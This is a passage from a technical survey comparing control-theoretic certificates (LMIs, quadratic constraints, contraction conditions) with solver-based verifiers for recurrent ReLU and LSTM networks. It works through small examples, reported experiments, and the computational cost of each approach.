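Both units start at 0, so they are equal at every step. The output is always 0, and the true gain is 0.

Suppose a certificate uses one slope constraint for each unit, w(z − w) ≥ 0. ReLU satisfies this constraint, but so do the identity function, w = z, and the zero function, w = 0. The constraints don't require a and c to use the same function, so the proof must also cover a network in which a uses the identity and c uses the zero function. In that network c stays at 0 and the output is a, which follows a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + x(t). This network has a gain of 2, as does the original unit a, so no choice of P and Λ can prove a bound below 2 for the original network. Using the exact ReLU equation w(z − w) = 0 for each unit separately doesn't lower the bound, because the identity and the zero function satisfy it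 too.

The missing fact is that both units apply the same function. Any two points on the graph of a function with slopes between 0 and 1 satisfy

(w_a − w_c)((z_a − z_c) − (w_a − w_c)) ≥ 0

This inequality, which the incremental certificates applied to one unit in two runs, also applies to two units in one run. Let e = a − c. The input cancels in z_a − z_c, which leaves 0.5e(t), so by the inequality e(t+1) lies between 0 and 0.5e(t). With V = (4/3)e², the dissipation inequality then holds with γ = 0. The strict LMI also needs a small positive definite term in V, and with that term it is feasible for every positive γ. Vahedi Noori and colleagues give the general form of such constraints for repeated activations, wᵀQ(z − w) ≥ 0, where the off-diagonal entries of Q must be zero or negative and each row and column must have a non-negative sum. Here Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

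Bound propagation has the same weakness. With |x| ≤ 1, its simplest form can prove only that y lies between −1.75 and 1.75 after three steps. Lin and Hong's parallel lines let the two units' outputs differ by 0.5 after a single step, because one unit may be on the upper line while the other is on the lower one. A MILP solver returns 0 for the difference. Ordinary induction proves that y = 0 at every step, because if a = c before an update, then a = c after it.

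### Stable networks without a quadratic V

Better constraints cannot always rescue a certificate. Consider a network with no input:

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t))

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(−h₁(t))

The network reaches zero within three steps from any starting state. After one step neither unit is negative, after two steps h₂ is 0, and after three steps both units are 0. But no quadratic function V(h) = hᵀPh decreases at every step. From (−1, 0) the network moves to (0, 1), then to (1, 0), then to (0, 0). V has the same value at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so it cannot decrease at both of the steps between them.

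A solver can prove this kind of stability by unrolling the network for three steps from every state with both units between −1 and 1. Multiplying the starting state by a positive number multiplies every later state by the same number, so the result extends to all starting states.

The control-theoretic remedy is to link consecutive steps. After the first step, h₁(t) and h₂(t+1) are both ReLU outputs, so the product h₂(t+1)h₁(t) cannot be negative. But if h₂(t+1) were positive, it would equal −h₁(t), and the product would be negative. So h₂(t+1) must be 0. From then on, V = h₁² + 2h₂² falls at every step until the state is zero.

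A certificate that covers every input can also fail to prove properties that hold only for some inputs. If the input to unit a is never positive, a stays at 0 and the true gain is 0, but a certificate for all inputs cannot prove a gain bound below 2.

### Tighter constraints for ReLU

Vahedi Noori and colleagues computed gain bounds for a small example with two ReLUs. They compared constraints that use only the slope of the activation with constraints specific to ReLU, both of which link the two units. They also compared their earlier method, which links only the steps inside a block of N + 1, with dynamic constraints. Dynamic constraints link the activations' current inputs and outputs to stored ones from the last N steps, so the window moves forward with each step. V can then also depend on the stored values.

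| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, in blocks | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| Slope, dynamic | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU, in blocks | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

The true gain is unreported, but it is at least 1, because a single pulse on the first input appears at the output in the same step at full size. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 14% too high, and the bound of 14.22 is more than twelve times the true gain. A longer memory cannot make the best dynamic bound worse, because a certificate for N steps remains valid for N + 1. This one academic example shows that the loss can be this large, but it does not establish the typical loss.

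There is a limit to what quadratic constraints can express. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe every quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. They consider each pattern of positive and negative inputs separately. Let D be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each unit whose input is positive or zero and −1 for every other unit, and let |z| be the vector of absolute values. Then

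z = D|z|

w = ½(I + D)|z|

For a fixed pattern, any quadratic expression in z and w becomes a quadratic expression in |z| alone. The constraint is valid for that pattern exactly when this expression is non-negative for every |z| with non-negative entries, which means that its matrix is *copositive*. A complete description needs one copositivity condition for each of the 2ⁿ patterns.

Only two functions satisfy all of these constraints: ReLU and its flipped copy, −ReLU(−z). Quadratic constraints cannot separate them, because reversing the signs of z and w leaves every product unchanged. Using the flipped copy at every step would be harmless, since in a network without biases it only reverses the sign of every state in a run. But constraints that treat each step separately also allow the network to switch between the two functions. In the three-step example, this switching makes the state cycle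 forever through (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). Constraints that link consecutive steps rule this out.

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is hard, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead require it to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries, a standard substitute that an SDP can handle. This substitute is exact for up to four ReLUs, but it can reject valid constraints for five or more.

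In a test system with four ReLUs, a factor α sets how strongly the ReLUs feed back into the linear part. The complete set of constraints proves stability for α up to about 1.10, but the standard constraints prove it only for α below 0.699. The standard constraints therefore fail to prove a true property for every system between these values.

Their other example is a feed-forward network with three ReLUs, for which they bounded the ratio of output change to input change. The usual slope constraints gave a bound of 1.2528, and the complete incremental set gave 1.1817. The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the complete set's bound was exact to four decimal places and the usual bound was about 6% too high. This example disproves their initial conjecture that the usual slope constraints might already be complete.

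### What "sharp" means for contraction conditions

Contraction conditions have to cover a class of activation functions, and the width of the class matters. Gokhale and colleagues point out that some recent conditions allow slopes between −1 and 1, although ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease. They study continuous-time networks as well as discrete ones. In continuous time the state follows

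dh/dt = −h + φ(Wh + Ux + b)

A certificate that also covers activations with slope −1 would have to reject a single unit with W = −5, even though this unit contracts with any of the usual activations. If the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1, the difference between two runs shrinks at a rate of at least 1. If φ could have slope −1, the difference could grow at a rate of 4.

Checking whether one matrix P proves contraction for every activation in the class requires 2ⁿ matrix inequalities, one for each pattern of slopes 0 and 1. Gokhale and colleagues replace these with a single LMI that adds the slope constraints with non-negative weights. They call their conditions sharp, but only in the sense that the LMI is the strongest condition this way of combining the constraints can give. It can still reject networks that would pass all 2ⁿ checks.

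When W is symmetric, the certificates prove the best possible contraction rates. In continuous time, if the largest eigenvalue λ of W is between 0 and 1, the LMI proves contraction at rate 1 − λ. The network contracts at exactly this rate when its activation is the identity, so no certificate that covers the identity can prove a faster rate. For the plain discrete-time update, if all eigenvalues of W lie between −1 and 1, choosing P = I gives the best possible factor, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue.

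A contraction test can fail because the network doesn't contract, rather than because the test is conservative. Gokhale and colleagues examine a continuous-time network whose matrix W has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). It passes a weaker classical stability test. However, a proof of contraction needs P₂₂ > 4P₁₁ when the first unit has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, and P₁₁ > 4P₂₂ when the slopes are reversed. No positive definite P satisfies both. If the units are ReLUs and the inputs can turn each of them on and off, the network indeed doesn't contract. Alternately turning on each unit alone for a time of 1 makes a small difference between two runs nearly double with each full cycle.

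### Unrolling before solving the SDP

Some looseness comes from asking one certificate to cover all horizons. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, avoid this by combining tools from both traditions. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls the network for T steps, writes a slope constraint for every unit at every step, and solves an SDP for the smallest number L that it can prove in

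|Δy(T)| ≤ L √(|Δh(0)|² + Σ|Δx(t)|²)

L also covers differences in the starting state, which the incremental gains discussed so far do not. This matters for controllers that restart their model from a new estimate at every step, because the effect of an error in that estimate never has time to fade.

L concerns a single output instead of the total over a sequence. Hamelbeck and Schiffer justify this with an example in which the inputs of two runs differ by 4 and then by 3, and the outputs differ by 5 and then by 0. Over the whole sequence, the input and output differences both have Euclidean norm 5, so their ratio is 1. But the second input cannot have affected the first output, so the network amplified the first input difference by a factor of 5/4. To cover every output in a sequence, they solve one SDP for each length up to T and take the largest L.

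For unit a with a fixed starting state and T = 3, the SDP gives the exact value, √(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) ≈ 1.146. In the earlier classification example, the sequence 1, 1, 0.5 had a margin of 0.25. Dividing this by 1.146 gives a certified radius of 0.218, which is also exact, whereas the incremental gain of 2 gave a certified radius of only 0.125.

The experiments used 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three simulated tanks from the inflows. Since the true L was unknown, Hamelbeck and Schiffer looked for pairs of input sequences whose difference the network amplifies strongly. They used gradient search from five starting points and separately tried ten million random pairs.

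For sequences of one step, the proved bound was on average less than 1% above the largest ratio that the gradient search found. The gap widened with sequence length, which went up to 100 steps, and settled at about 30%. The largest ratio found by random sampling fell increasingly short of the gradient search's result, because random sequences rarely come close to the worst case. Sampling alone would therefore have made the networks seem much less sensitive than they are.

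The 30% is an upper limit on the average looseness, since the gradient search may have missed worse pairs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think it more likely that the approximations in the SDP add up over the steps. The networks were also fairly easy cases, because training had kept the largest singular value of W below 1, so each network passes the simplest contraction test with P = I. The results don't show how loose the bound is for networks that need a more carefully chosen P.

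Limiting every input to the range from −1 to 1 narrows the possible slopes at each step, but for these networks it lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average compared with allowing all inputs. This is probably because tanh is steepest near zero, so the most sensitive inputs were already inside the range.

### Queries that solver-based verifiers leave open

A complete solver fails to decide a bounded property of a ReLU network only if it runs out of time. Other methods also fail to decide some properties because they trade exactness for speed.

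RnnVerify, which bounds each memory unit by a limit that grows with time, is one of the faster but inexact methods. Jacoby and colleagues tested it on six speaker-recognition networks, using 25 inputs per network and every horizon from 2 to 20. For each combination, they checked whether changes of at most 0.01 to the input values could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. RnnVerify proved that this could not happen in 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%, and left the other 931 open. The detailed results show that the failures are very uneven.

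| Memory units | Proved, all horizons (of 475) | Horizon 2 (of 25) | Horizon 10 (of 25) | Horizon 20 (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 2 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers of 2 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One layer of 4 | 336 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| Layers of 4 and 2 | 329 | 25 | 16 | 15 |
| Two layers of 4 | 240 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| One layer of 8 | 64 | 25 | 2 | 2 |

RnnVerify proved all 150 queries at horizon 2, 90 at horizon 10 and 87 at horizon 20, so nearly all of the decline occurs by horizon 10. The number of units in a layer matters at least as much as the horizon. With eight units in one layer, the tool proved 5 of 25 queries at horizon 3. The overall figure of 67% depends heavily on how many of the test networks were very small.

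Some of the 931 open queries may involve networks that really are vulnerable, so not all of them count as failures to prove a true property. Jacoby and colleagues describe these results as inconclusive. A search for adversarial inputs could have identified some of the false properties, but only a stronger proof method could resolve the remaining queries. In a few cases, the tool proved a query at one horizon after failing at a shorter one, which Jacoby and colleagues attribute to numerical instability in the underlying solvers.

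In LSTMs, the products of gates and memory also loosen the bounds. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVER, an early verifier that encloses each product between two planes. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a single LSTM cell that has one input x between −1.2 and 1.2 and two outputs, h₁ and h₂. The property is that h₂ is always larger than h₁. Evaluating the cell directly gives a smallest difference h₂ − h₁ of about 0.10, so the property is true.

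PROVER finds a plane below a product by sampling points, solving a linear program for the plane that fits most closely beneath them, and shifting that plane down far enough to lie below the product everywhere. In the example, the resulting planes are the tightest possible for each product on its own, but combining them proves only that h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.11.

A plane that is looser on average may give a better final lower bound, because it may be tighter at the inputs where h₂ and h₁ come closest. PROVER therefore computes several valid planes for each product and uses gradient descent to find the weighted average of them that raises the final bound the most. Any such average is also a valid plane, so the search cannot make the proof unsound. In the example, the search raises the bound above zero, which proves the property.

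None of these experiments runs a control-theoretic certificate and a solver-based verifier on the same networks. Hamelbeck and Schiffer compare their bounds with searches for sensitive inputs, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues compare different quadratic constraints. Jacoby and colleagues compare RnnVerify with the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues on a seventh, smaller network. Both tools proved every query there, so the comparison measures only speed. The 30% gap and the 67% success rate come from different networks and measure different things, so they don't show which kind of method misses more true properties. Local robustness would make a fair test, because both kinds of method can prove it. The test would measure the share of inputs each method certifies at a given radius, and an adversarial search would show how many of the remaining inputs are not robust.

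### What a failed proof tells the user

A failed certificate does not come with a counterexample, but an SDP solver usually also returns a dual solution, which sometimes contains a candidate for the worst case.

In the unrolled problem, the dual solution is a positive semidefinite matrix Z whose entries represent products of the differences Δx and Δh between two runs, scaled so that the total difference in inputs and starting states has size 1. If Z has rank one, it equals ζζᵀ, where the vector ζ lists one consistent set of differences. The user can then look for two input sequences that produce these differences and run the network on both. If the outputs differ by L times the size of the input difference, the bound is exact and the pair is a true worst case. If Z has a higher rank, it combines several sets of differences and doesn't give the user a single one to test.

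For unit a over three steps, ζ gives input changes in the proportions 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting 0.19 times these values from the inputs 1, 1 and 0.5 lowers a(3) from 1.25 to the threshold of 1. This change has a total size of 0.218, so no larger radius can be correct.

When the twin units have separate slope constraints, a dual solution can describe a pair of runs in which a responds to the input and c does not. In the real network, both units respond equally and the output stays at 0. The user can infer from this mismatch that the proof failed because of the constraints, and that the certificate needs a constraint that links the two units.

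Bound propagation also provides a candidate counterexample when it fails to prove a property. In the LSTM example, the planes reduce to a lower bound of about −0.03x − 0.08, which is smallest at x = 1.2. Running the cell on this input gives a difference of 0.10, so it does not violate the property. The user still has no proof, but knows that the planes are too loose at this input.

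## Cost as the hidden state and the sequence grow

A control-theoretic certificate takes more computation as the hidden dimension n grows, but no more for a longer horizon T. The computation needed for an exact solver-based proof depends on both. The table shows the size of the problem each method must handle for a network with 100 hidden units and three inputs.

| Method | What grows | 10 steps | 100 steps |
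|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and gain LMI | Unknowns, about n²/2 | 5,151 | 5,151 |
| RNN-SDP (finite horizon) | Rows of the matrix, 3T + n(T + 1) | 1,130 | 10,400 |
| MILP with one copy of the update per step | Binary variables, up to nT | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| MILP that unrolls again for each action | Binary variables, up to nT(T + 1)/2 | 5,500 | 505,000 |
| Exact reachable sets | Number of sets, up to 2^(nT) | 2^1,000 | 2^10,000 |
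| RnnVerify's snapshot network | Neurons added to the original | 1 | 1 |

These counts predict the running time of an SDP fairly well, but not that of a MILP, which depends on how many on/off patterns the solver can rule out early.

### Solving for P

The standard solvers for SDPs are interior-point methods, which improve a first guess over a few dozen iterations. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations with one equation per unknown. In the gain LMI, the symmetric matrix P contributes n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, the diagonal matrix Λ contributes n, and γ² is one more:

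p = n(n + 1)/2 + n + 1

Solving p equations takes about p³/3 operations if the system has no special structure. Since p is roughly n²/2 for a network with n units, this is about n⁶/24, so doubling n multiplies the work by 64. The solver also has to store p² numbers. The table assumes 30 iterations, 10¹¹ operations per second and 8 bytes per number.

| Hidden units | Unknowns | Operations per iteration | Memory | Total time |
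|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 9.6 × 10⁴ | 35 kB | under 1 ms |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ | 212 MB | 14 seconds |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 TB | 146 days |

These times exclude setting up the equations, which can take as long as solving them. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the same obstacle for networks that estimate a system's state: the matrix in the LMI grows with every neuron and layer, and the SDP becomes impractical to solve for large networks.

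Tighter constraints on the activations add unknowns. The ReLU constraints that Vahedi Noori and colleagues use in their stability analysis link every pair of units, which takes 2n² + n multipliers instead of n. With 100 units, the total rises from 5,151 unknowns to 25,151, and each iteration takes about 116 times as long. If the constraints also link N consecutive steps, nN replaces n in the multiplier count. The complete set of ReLU constraints takes far more computation still, because their formulation needs one copositivity condition for each of the 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or 1,024 conditions for 10 units and about a million for 20.

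Vahedi Noori and colleagues report running times only for small hand-built systems. With the solver SDPT3, computing a gain bound for a system with four states and two ReLUs took between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds, depending on how many steps the constraints linked. Searching for the largest stable feedback strength in a system with two states and one ReLU took about five seconds and required solving between 11 and 17 SDPs. They leave larger recurrent networks to future work.

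Much larger trained networks have certificates, but these come from training rather than from an SDP solved afterwards. The contracting networks of Revay and Manchester had up to three layers of 64 units, and the recurrent equilibrium networks of Revay and colleagues had about 118,000 parameters. These sizes do not show how large an already trained network an LMI solver can handle.

### Cheaper certificates

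Fixing P as the identity takes the least computation, because only the largest singular value of W is left to compute. A diagonal P is less restrictive and adds only n unknowns. The LMI then has 2n + 1 unknowns, or 2,001 for a network with 1,000 units. A solver that exploits this structure needs on the order of n³ operations per iteration, which makes 1,000 units practical on an ordinary computer.

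A diagonal P is enough for the two-unit network, where it proves contraction for any factor above 0.5, but it cannot prove contraction for the ReLU network whose weight matrix W has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6). Suppose two runs differ by 1 in both units and both units are switched on. After one step the differences are 1.2 and −1.2. With a diagonal P, the squared distance V = P₁₁Δ₁² + P₂₂Δ₂² grows by a factor of 1.44 whatever P₁₁ and P₂₂ are. With an off-diagonal term, V = Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂ falls from 3 to 1.44. This V falls to at most 0.48 of its previous value for every pair of states, so the network is contracting.

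P can also be block diagonal, which falls between these extremes. If 1,000 units form ten groups of 100 and P links only units in the same group, the LMI has 51,501 unknowns instead of 501,501. By the same estimate, the time drops from 146 days to about four hours. This restriction can rule out a proof only if the groups interact. For networks made of identical contracting parts connected in an undirected graph, Gokhale and colleagues give conditions under which the whole network is also contracting.

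The LMI can also be made smaller for recurrent systems that keep their memory in a linear part and pass it through a deep feed-forward network at every step. The full LMI for such a system has a row for every neuron in every layer. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) derives smaller conditions whose size depends on the last two layers and not on the number of layers. With ten layers of 100 neurons, the LMI then covers the linear part plus 200 neurons instead of 1,000.

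The simplest way to make the LMI small is to replace the feed-forward network with one bound on how much it can amplify a difference between inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that this discards information about how the network and the linear part interact, so the result can be very conservative. They use conditions that keep some of that information and include the single-bound test as a special case, and they adjust the remaining variables over several rounds to tighten the result.

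Networks that are stable by construction need no SDP. A recurrent equilibrium network computes a positive definite matrix from unconstrained parameters, which takes on the order of n³ operations per training step. Gokhale and colleagues derive a similar construction for their own contraction LMI. It can produce every weight matrix that satisfies the LMI, and they use it to train image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither construction helps an engineer prove something about a network that has already been trained.

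### When the SDP covers a fixed horizon

RNN-SDP, the method of Hamelbeck and Schiffer, gets tighter bounds by using an SDP that grows with the horizon. Its matrix has a row for every input, every initial hidden value and every hidden value at every later step. The SDP has no matrix P, only one multiplier for each unit at each step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested 100 networks and solved a separate SDP for each length from 1 to 100, or 10,000 SDPs in total. They do not report running times.

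RNN-SDP is based on LipSDP, which bounds the sensitivity of feed-forward networks, so LipSDP's memory use suggests where RNN-SDP might run out of memory. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) measured LipSDP's memory use on small and medium problems and found that a quadratic curve fits the data. Extrapolating the curve gives a maximum problem size of about 1,800 on a computer with 120 GB of memory. RNN-SDP with three inputs could handle 100 steps with 14 hidden units, or 16 steps with 100 hidden units, if the same limit applied.

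A solver can reduce the computation further by using the zeros in the matrix. Most entries are zero because each constraint involves only one input and the hidden states just before and after it. A standard result for matrices with this chain-like pattern lets the solver replace the single large inequality with T small ones, each with 2n + m rows, where m is the size of each input. The small inequalities share a symmetric n × n matrix at each step, which acts like a P that can change over time. The computation for a single sequence length T then grows in proportion to T. This method works best for long sequences and small hidden states, because the extra matrices make the computation grow as n⁶ again.

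### What NP-completeness implies

Jacoby and colleagues recall that verifying a feed-forward ReLU network is NP-complete, even when linear inequalities describe both the inputs and the unwanted outputs. This means that a violation has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, since only a linear program remains once the on/off pattern of the ReLUs is given. It also means that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into a ReLU verification problem of moderate size.

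The same holds for a recurrent network with horizon T, if the problem size includes all T copies of the update. Unrolling turns the recurrent problem into a feed-forward one with nT hidden units. Conversely, a recurrent network can imitate any feed-forward network by computing one layer per step. Its hidden state has a group of units for each layer, and each group takes input only from the group before it.

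The complete verifiers in use take exponential time in the worst case, since branch and bound may have to examine a large share of the 2^(nT) patterns. NP-completeness does not imply that every algorithm needs exponential time, because a polynomial-time algorithm exists if and only if P equals NP, which is still an open question.

Bound propagation avoids the search. Computing a lower and an upper bound for each unit takes a few times n²T operations. The linear version, which traces each unit's bounds back to the inputs, takes about n³T²/2 operations, because the units at step t require t backward steps of n³ operations each. For 100 units and 100 steps, that is 5 × 10⁹ operations, which take well under a second at the speed assumed above. The number of operations becomes exponential again if the method splits units to tighten its bounds, since k splits can produce 2^k cases. Lin and Hong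 limit the splitting for this reason.

### Measured times for exact verification

Hosseini and colleagues give the clearest comparison of exact methods, testing three of them on the same simulated moon lander. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and wind makes the lander's motion uncertain. Each method checks whether the lander's tilt is below a given limit after t steps. The table gives the range of run times in seconds across three tilt limits, with a maximum of 10,000 seconds per run.

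| Steps | Unrolling for each action | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timeout | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

For five actions, the unrolling method of Akintunde and colleagues needs up to 960 binary variables for the recurrent units, while the recursive encoding of Hosseini and Lomuscio needs up to 320. The recursive encoding is about 100 times faster at five steps, a much larger difference than the threefold reduction in variables.

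The newest method adds bound propagation. Hosseini and colleagues describe it as about an order of magnitude faster than the plain recursive encoding at larger horizons, though their table shows it only 3.5 to 4 times as fast at ten steps. The difference in growth rate may matter more. Between five and ten steps, each extra step nearly doubled the plain encoding's time but multiplied the newest method's by 1.5 to 1.6. If that rate continued, the newest method would reach the 10,000-second limit at around 16 to 18 steps.

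For comparison, a gain LMI for 64 hidden units has 2,145 unknowns, and by the earlier estimate a solver would take about a second, whatever the horizon. But the certificate would bound only the controller's gain. To prove anything about the lander's tilt, it would also have to cover the lander's motion.

In the Cart Pole experiments, the property has no horizon: the cart must stay near the centre and the pole's angle must never exceed a limit. The tool searches for an invariant over at most nine updates. For a network with one layer of 16 units it found a violation within three seconds at every limit, and for two layers of 16 units it found a proof within 12 seconds. A single layer of 32 units has the same total number of units as two layers of 16, but it was much harder:

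| Limit on the angle | π/40 | π/30 | π/20 | π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one layer of 32 units | 41 seconds | timeout | 7,571 seconds | timeout |

The 41-second run proved the strictest limit. A pole that never exceeds π/40 never exceeds the three looser limits either, so this proof covers them too. The two timeouts therefore show that the search can fail on a property that follows from one it has proved. A user with several limits to check would do well to start with the strictest.

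Claims that something eventually happens also took a long time to check. Checking whether a pendulum eventually swings upright took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds for networks with one layer of 20 units, with searches of up to 20 steps. For networks with two layers of 10 units, one run took 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out. In another experiment, with two or four agents each controlled by a network with two layers of eight units, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

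### RnnVerify and exact reachable sets

RnnVerify avoids most of this growth because its main queries cover a single update at an unspecified time. On a small speaker-recognition network, Jacoby and colleagues solved a query with a horizon of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours. On the 2,850 queries for their six larger networks, RnnVerify took a median of 5.4 seconds, a mean of 49 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It spent 85% of its time checking whether its proposed limits were invariants. These networks have about 220 neurons each, but only two to eight of them have memory, so the experiments test long horizons much more thoroughly than large hidden states.

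Later results cast doubt on some of RnnVerify's answers. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) analysed the same small network with an exact method. Jacoby and colleagues had reported it robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20, but Tran and colleagues found violations for 12 of them at horizon 20. Jacoby and colleagues asked whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, while Tran and colleagues asked whether any speaker could, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, Tran and colleagues report that RnnVerify still declared the network robust for all inputs when they allowed changes 100 times as large. The 2.5-second result is evidence of speed, but the answer itself remains uncertain until someone resolves this conflict.

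Like the method of Zhang and colleagues, the exact method follows the reachable states as a growing collection of sets. At horizon 20 it was about ten times faster on average than the unrolling tool. Its cost varied enormously between inputs. For 10 of the 25, a single set was enough at horizon 20, and the analysis took at most 0.03 seconds. The average was 25 seconds, and two inputs accounted for 87% of the total time. The slowest input shows how the number of sets can grow:

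| Horizon | Number of sets | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

These four counts are Fibonacci numbers five places apart, so the number of sets grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step. This is much slower than the worst case of 2ⁿ per step, but still exponential. If the pattern continued to horizon 40, there would be about 63 million sets, and at the latest growth rate the analysis would take nearly two years.

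Tran and colleagues also offer an approximate version that keeps a single set. It encloses each uncertain ReLU in a triangle, which adds one variable and three constraints. It can compute the range of each ReLU's input by solving linear programs, or estimate the range more quickly, which makes the triangles larger. The table compares both options with RnnVerify at horizon 20. Each entry gives the number of inputs proved robust, out of 25, and the average time.

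| Memory units | RnnVerify | One set, ranges from linear programs | One set, quick ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 2 | 25 in 5.0 s | 23 in 0.08 s | 23 in 0.05 s |
| Two layers of 2 | 25 in 8.3 s | 9 in 92 s | 6 in 0.28 s |
| One layer of 4 | 12 in 151 s | 25 in 0.13 s | 24 in 0.05 s |
| Layers of 4 and 2 | 15 in 14 s | 18 in 14 s | 15 in 0.33 s |
| Two layers of 4 | 8 in 2.6 s | 21 in 509 s | 12 in 0.43 s |
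| One layer of 8 | 2 in 14 s | 17 in 11 s | 9 in 0.07 s |

With quick ranges, the method proved 89 of the 150 queries, about as many as RnnVerify's 87, and averaged less than half a second on every network. With linear programs it proved 113, but the running time grew quickly with the horizon. Keeping a single set prevents the number of sets from exploding, but that set gains new variables and constraints at every step, so the linear programs take longer to solve. For the network with two layers of four units, the average time rose from 0.07 seconds at horizon 5 to 509 seconds at horizon 20.

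Gated networks are slow to verify too. Marzari and Marchesini applied a method based on linear bounds to GRU controllers that navigate a grid. It took several minutes on a 4 × 4 grid and more than 18 minutes on an 8 × 8 grid. Their own sampling method produced comparable figures in milliseconds, but these are statistical estimates, not proofs.

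## Using stability certificates to help a solver

If a control-theoretic certificate proves a fact about every state a network can reach, a solver can assume that fact and search only the states that satisfy it. The certificate can serve as an extra assumption in an induction proof, supply the constants in a MILP, or justify looking at only the last few steps of a run.

### An invariant set as a lemma

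Ordinary induction fails to prove b ≤ 2 in the two-unit network because the solver finds the unreachable state a = 100, b = 0. The invariant interval for a excludes this state. If the induction step assumes a(t) ≤ 2 as well as b(t) ≤ 2, then b(t+1) = a(t) ≤ 2 follows. This proof needs one copy of the update, while 2-induction needs two.

To see why this is sound, suppose the property failed, and take the first step at which it did. The state just before that step satisfies the property, because no earlier step failed, and the lemma, because every reachable state does. But the solver has shown that no state satisfying both can lead to a violation. If the lemma were false for some reachable state, this argument would be invalid, and the solver would not detect the error.

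Gurfinkel and Ivrii define k-induction relative to an extra formula F in the same way, adding F to the assumptions about earlier states but not to the conclusion. Their definition requires F to hold only in the initial states, so a successful induction step completes the proof only if F is also shown to hold at every later step. When F describes an invariant set from a certificate, the certificate already proves this.

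Extra invariants are standard in software verification. According to *Augmenting Interpolation-Based Model Checking with Auxiliary Invariants (Extended Version)* (2024), it is well known that the assumption in k-induction is often too weak on its own. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) keeps searching for stronger invariants while k-induction runs, and each new proof attempt uses all the invariants found so far. In its experiments, it outperformed other k-induction verifiers. Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)*, add invariants in the form of linear inequalities to k-induction for embedded programs, including control software. These invariants come from analysing the program, not from a stability proof.

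### From an ellipsoid to linear constraints

A stability LMI usually gives an ellipsoid hᵀPh ≤ 1, but a MILP accepts only linear constraints. The simplest remedy is to enclose the ellipsoid in a box. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

hᵢ = (P^(−1/2) eᵢ)ᵀ (P^(1/2) h) ≤ √(eᵢᵀP⁻¹eᵢ) · √(hᵀPh) ≤ √((P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

The same limit applies to −hᵢ, so |hᵢ| ≤ √((P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ). The ellipsoid reaches this limit at h = P⁻¹eᵢ/√((P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), so no smaller axis-aligned box contains it.

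For the two-unit network, the ellipse a²/4 + (b − a)²/4 ≤ 1 is invariant. If we write it as xᵀPx ≤ 1 with x = (a, b), then P⁻¹ has rows (4, 4) and (4, 8), and the square roots of its diagonal entries give |a| ≤ 2 and |b| ≤ 2.83. The ellipse alone is too loose to prove b ≤ 2, but ordinary induction proves it with these two bounds as a lemma, because the bound on a is tight.

The box bounds each unit separately, so it loses the relationships between the units' values. In this example, its area is 1.8 times that of the ellipse. The extra area includes the corner a = 2, b = −2.83, where the left side of the ellipse's inequality is 6.8, although it is at most 1 for points in the ellipse. The volume ratio grows quickly with the hidden dimension, and for ten units the box has at least 400 times the volume of the ellipsoid.

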